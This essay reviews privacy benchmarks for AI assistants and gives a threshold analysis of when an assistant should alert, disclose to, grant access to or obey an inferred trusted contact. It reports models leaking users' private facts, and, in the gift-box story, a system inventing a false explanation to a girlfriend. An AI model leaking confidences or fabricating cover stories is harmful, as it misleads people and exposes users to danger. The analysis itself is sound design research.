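A model with a simple prompt named exactly the right people for 22% of 50 such questions, and EP-Mem did so for 68%. In a separate test with 94 replies, the share containing at least one forbidden fact fell from 73.8% to 18.0%. Some replies still leaked forbidden facts even though the user had written the rules herself.

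The design may account for less of the gain than it seems to. Sun and colleagues don't make clear whether the simply prompted model had the user's rules. When they removed only the step that judges permission, accuracy fell to 28%, so the rest of the system was not enough on its own. But on a subset of 25 questions, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 64% without the privacy layer and 68% with it, a difference of one question. The researchers also gave the models the relevant conversations, because existing memory software found only about half of them.

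A reply that leaks nothing can still be bad. In one story, a man's girlfriend asks about a gift box she saw him hand to a woman at a party. A comparison system that could read only conversations involving the girlfriend answered with a made-up explanation about an intern and a thermos. The scoring counted this as no leak because the explanation was false.

Sun and colleagues argue that a relationship, and the permissions that come with it, "should be, and can only be, defined by the user". They borrow this from communication privacy management, a theory that treats people as the owners of their private information. They are convincing that the user should decide, because the brother's closeness gives nobody else the right to choose what he hears. The case that only the user can know what the permissions are is weaker, since their own system infers some exceptions from past conversations.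 They add that writing rules is practical because a user needs detailed ones for only a few close relationships.

### Obeying a label that may be wrong

AgentSocialBench (Wang and Jiang, 2026) has 352 invented scenarios in which assistants coordinate plans while holding private information. In one, a woman with breast cancer wants to join a group hike. Her health assistant must tell her social assistant that she needs a short, shaded trail, and nobody in the group should learn why.

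The eight models stated or hinted at 40% to 67% of the private items when a user's own assistants passed information between areas such as health and social life. When an assistant dealt with another person on the user's behalf, the range was 21% to 30%. Detailed privacy instructions made little difference to average leakage, which fell from 0.36 to 0.32 in two-party scenarios and rose from 0.11 to 0.13 in larger groups. The instructions prevented most outright disclosures, but they also gave the models phrases such as "has some health considerations", which the models then used about subjects they would otherwise not have mentioned.

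In contrast to EP-Bench, models followed sharing rules almost perfectly in a test of 28 scenarios, scoring 0.99 to 1.00. The researchers told each assistant whether a contact was close, a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, and that sharing rules differed between these groups. For example, a woman with diabetes might let her sister know the diagnosis, a friend know only that she is managing a health condition, and a stranger know nothing. These scenarios were much simpler than months of conversation with exceptions, which may explain the difference in results. When trust is inferred, however, an assistant that follows the rules will also act on wrong labels. If software wrongly labels the former partner "close", the assistant will tell him whatever close contacts may hear.

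Small leaks also add up over repeated use. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models ten synthetic user profiles, with an average of 147 personal details each, and asked them to write messages to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a close friend. It counted a detail as leaked if it appeared even once where it did not belong, across all of a user's tasks and five attempts at each. Leak rates ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each task.

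The strictness is reasonable because nobody can take back a disclosure. If each message has a 1% chance of revealing a particular secret, the chance that at least one of 100 independent messages reveals it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

GPT-5 misjudged what to tell a recipient even when it knew she was a close friend. When it explained a user's recent life changes to her, it included only 11% of the relationship details labeled necessary in the benchmark. A third of the job details labeled inappropriate appeared in at least one of its five drafts. GPT-5 had also produced these labels, under instructions to imagine people with different attitudes to privacy, so another person might label the details differently. With stricter prompts, the messages revealed fewer inappropriate details but also omitted more necessary ones.

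All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *CI-Work*, a benchmark for workplace assistants, found violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%, and the more useful assistants often leaked more information.

### When acting on an estimate pays

Let p be the probability that a contact is the right person to involve. If he is, involving him makes the outcome better than doing nothing by an amount B. If he is not, it makes the outcome worse than doing nothing by an amount H. The expected gain from acting is

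pB − (1 − p)H

which is positive only when

p > H / (H + B)

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it equivalently as 1 / (1 + B/H). Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the idea to a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that he wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, the program did nothing, asked him, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

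When the trust model with an AUC of 0.70 flagged contacts from the woman's list, about 35% of them were people she trusted. Suppose that in a crisis, alerting the wrong person does three times as much harm as alerting the right one does good. The threshold is then 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, which is well above 35%. If the assistant only uses the estimate to put likely contacts at the top of a list, she only has to scroll for a moment when it guesses wrong. If H is a tenth of B in this case, the threshold is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%, which is well below 35%.

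| | Crisis alert | Ordering a contact list |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a wrong choice | 3B | 0.1B |
| Probability needed | 75% | 9% |
| Expected gain for an average flagged contact (35%) | −1.60B | +0.29B |
| Expected gain for the top-ranked contact (51%) | −0.96B | +0.46B |

The same estimate is therefore good enough for sorting names but far too weak for sending an alert. These figures are illustrative, and B is much larger in a crisis than when she is looking for a phone number.

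The last row covers the top-ranked contact because an assistant that sends one alert would choose that contact rather than an average one. With the bell curves from the earlier calculation, the contact ranked first among her 100 has about a 51% chance of being someone she trusts. That is well above 35%, but acting still loses on average.

A better model, with an AUC of 0.93, could pass the test, since the same calculation gives its top contact about a 98% chance of being trusted, well above 75%. But this relies on the bell curves being accurate at the top of the list, where unusual contacts collect. For example, no smooth curve fitted to acquaintances and colleagues would predict the score of an untrusted former partner who sent dozens of messages a day.

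p must also account for more than trust, because the right person for an alert is someone she trusts in this matter who will also see the message and be able to help. An unseen alert does little good, though it may also do little harm. If the top contact has a 51% chance of being trusted, and a trusted contact has a 70% chance of seeing an alert in time, the chance of both is about 36%.

The threshold also depends on what the user values, so a single cut-off would not suit every user. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a factor for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. If a woman would find it twice as bad for the wrong person to hear about her crisis, H doubles from 3B to 6B and the threshold rises from 75% to 86%.

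An assistant can also lower H by doing less. Horvitz recommended making a service less precise when the software is uncertain, since a modest action done correctly is better than an ambitious one that needs undoing. A message that says only "please call her" reveals less than one that describes a crisis, though this would not help much if the contact were the person she was afraid of. If the vaguer message reduced H from 3B to B, the threshold would fall to 50%, and alerting the top-ranked contact would be about as good as doing nothing.

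### What a question is worth

Asking the user adds a third option. Suppose that the assistant proposes a contact and she gives a correct answer, and let C be the cost of the question in time, delay and annoyance. The assistant then involves the contact only if he is the right person, so the expected gain is

pB − C

Asking is better than doing nothing when C is less than pB, and better than acting at once when C is less than (1 − p)H, the expected harm that the question prevents. In the crisis case, if C is 0.05B, asking about an average flagged contact is worth 0.35B − 0.05B = 0.30B, compared with zero for doing nothing and −1.60B for sending the alert. With the same C and H, asking is the best choice for any p between 5% and about 98%.

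For the contact list, asking a question may take longer than the scrolling it would save. If so, C is larger than B, and the assistant should show its best guess.

Medicine has the same pattern. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, recommend a diagnostic test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide whether to ask questions in a similar way, so that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

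*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for language models. The system lists several things a user might mean and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. It then estimates how much each answer would improve its next action, and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a household planning task with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

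When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the system often found no benefit in asking first. This makes sense for a draft email, but the woman can't take back an alert that has already reached her former partner. In the same study, ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. A more capable assistant may therefore be no more likely to ask when it should.

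In a crisis, the calculation doesn't hold if the user can't answer. The woman hasn't answered a first message asking if she is all right. If there is only a 10% chance that she will answer a second, the value of sending it falls to 0.1 × 0.35B − 0.05B = −0.015B.

The assistant therefore needs to ask before anything goes wrong. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without being told to, distinguishes general questions about what a user usually wants from questions about the present moment. "Whom should I contact if you may be in danger?" is a general question, so the user can answer it months in advance. The paper also suggests letting users postpone or limit questions, and adds that an assistant might wait until it is clear who will be affected.

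Asking in advance troubles many people who will never need an alert, but the burden is small. Suppose that one user in 1,000 needs an alert and that 90% of the contacts people name are good choices. If H is three times B, an alert to a named contact is worth 0.9B − 0.1 × 3B = 0.6B on average. Asking is then worthwhile if B exceeds about 1,700 times the burden of answering. If answering takes a minute, B need only exceed about 28 hours of a user's time. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact has users choose someone in advance.

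### Alerts, disclosure, access and instructions

The four kinds of delegation differ greatly in how much harm a wrong choice does and in how much opportunity there is to ask. The ratios in this table are also invented.

| Action | Harm ÷ benefit | Probability needed | Can the assistant ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a crisis alert | 3 | 75% | Only reliably in advance |
| Sharing a diagnosis | 10 | 91% | Usually |
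| Giving access to an account | 50 | 98% | Almost always |
| Following an instruction to add a calendar entry | 0.5 | 33% | Yes, but it may not be worth the interruption |
| Following an instruction to send money | 100 | 99% | Yes |

Crisis alerts are the hardest case because waiting for an answer can itself do harm.

An assistant that shares information must judge both the person and the content correctly. Suppose it has a 95% chance of choosing someone who may hear the diagnosis, and its message avoids all forbidden details 82% of the time, as EP-Mem's did. If the two are independent, it gets both right about 78% of the time, which is below 91%. The diagnosis can usually wait until the user has approved both the recipient and the wording.

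An assistant almost never needs to infer who should have access to an account. A user who wants her sister to see her photographs can say so, and she loses little if the assistant waits a day for her to confirm. Even under the stronger model, the 98% chance for the top contact only just reaches the threshold, and an assistant that opened accounts to several contacts would soon fall below it.

The right cut-off for acting on an instruction depends on what the message asks for. It should be higher for a bank transfer, which may be impossible to recover, than for a calendar entry, which is easy to delete. The assistant must also consider that someone else may have written the message. If a contact has a 95% chance of being trusted with money and the message has a 95% chance of really being from him, the chance that both are true is only about 90%. Asking the user to confirm a transfer is a small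 inconvenience compared with the money she could lose.

An assistant may also choose the right person and then carry out the task badly. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 206 office tasks involving email, calendars and contacts. The best model completed only 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its operations ran without an error. Some tasks needed tools that the models did not have, which makes the score harder to interpret. Still, an operation can run without an error on the wrong record, so an error-free log does not show that a message went to the right recipient.

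### When errors fall on the same people

The threshold rule uses average harm, which is misleading if the worst errors happen to the same group of users. That is likely here, because users often look close to abusive partners and relatives in the data.

Suppose an assistant picks the right contact for 900 of 1,000 users, and 50 of the 1,000 have a dangerous partner or relative. For those 50, a wrong pick alerts the dangerous person, which does 20B of harm. For everyone else, it bothers an unsuitable colleague or acquaintance, which does 0.2B of harm.

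| | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong picks among the 950 other users | 95 | 57 |
| Wrong picks among the 50 users in danger | 5 | 43 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Total gain if everyone needs one alert | 781B | 29B |

The accuracy is the same, but nearly all of the benefit disappears when the errors are concentrated. The total is still slightly positive, but the 50 users in danger lose about 17B each, while the others gain about 0.9B each. It's hard to defend a safety feature that helps most people by exposing those in the greatest danger.

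The total is also calculated as if everyone were equally likely to need an alert. If users with a dangerous partner or relative make up 5% of all users but 20% of emergencies, the assistant's error rate in emergencies is 22% rather than 10%. With harms weighted as before, the system now does far more harm than good, with a net loss of about 2,670B per 1,000 emergencies. A test on a random sample of users would still show 90% accuracy.

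Errors can also repeat for a single user. If the assistant wrongly infers that a user trusts her former partner, it may send him an alert, share her location with him and accept his instructions. All three mistakes come from the same bad estimate, so they won't cancel out as independent mistakes might. Asking her about him once could prevent all three, if she can answer freely.

### The cost of doing nothing

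If the assistant waits for a high probability before contacting anyone, a user whom a friend could have saved may die. The threshold already accounts for this serious objection, because B measures how much better off the user is than if the assistant does nothing. As inaction becomes more dangerous, B grows and the threshold falls.

In some emergencies this justifies acting on a weak estimate. Suppose a user has collapsed at home, and almost anyone who comes could call an ambulance. Alerting the wrong person might be embarrassing but is unlikely to be dangerous, so H might be half of B or less. At half, the threshold is 33%, and even an average flagged contact just passes it. The woman's situation is different because one of the likely candidates may be the source of the danger, so H could be as large as B.

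Doing nothing is also rarely the only alternative. An assistant could offer a crisis line, encourage her to call someone herself or, where the law and the service allow it, involve trained staff. If the best of these is worth A, alerting an inferred contact has to beat A instead of zero, and the threshold becomes

p > (H + A) / (H + B)

Let B be the benefit of alerting a contact the person trusts, H the harm of alerting one they don't trust, and A the benefit of offering other help instead. If H is half of B, alerting a contact is the better choice only when the chance that the person trusts them is above 33% with no other help available, or above 53% when A is 0.3B. The top-ranked contact's chance is 51%, slightly below the second threshold. These thresholds assume that the assistant must choose one option. If it can do both, A no longer affects the decision, unless alerting a contact makes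 the other help less effective.

A related objection is that people also choose confidants badly. They confide in gossips, stay loyal to friends who let them down and trust partners who hurt them. The same arithmetic applies to their choices: if H is three times B, at least 75% of the contacts they name must be good choices for alerts to be beneficial. At 70%, the average alert does more harm than good, by 0.2B. A company can't assume that a contact is safe just because the user typed the name, and it should find out how often such alerts go wrong.

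This weakens the case for naming contacts, but it does not by itself strengthen the case for inferring them, because a model trained on people's own ratings reproduces the mistakes in those ratings and adds new ones.

Who picks the contact also affects who decides to take the risk. A woman who names a friend she knows to be indiscreet may have decided she would rather have him there than nobody, and she can warn him in advance what to keep private. If the assistant picks him without asking, she hasn't made that decision. An assistant with good evidence that a contact is dangerous could reasonably tell her so in private and ask if she wants someone else. It would need much stronger evidence to replace her choice with its own guess.
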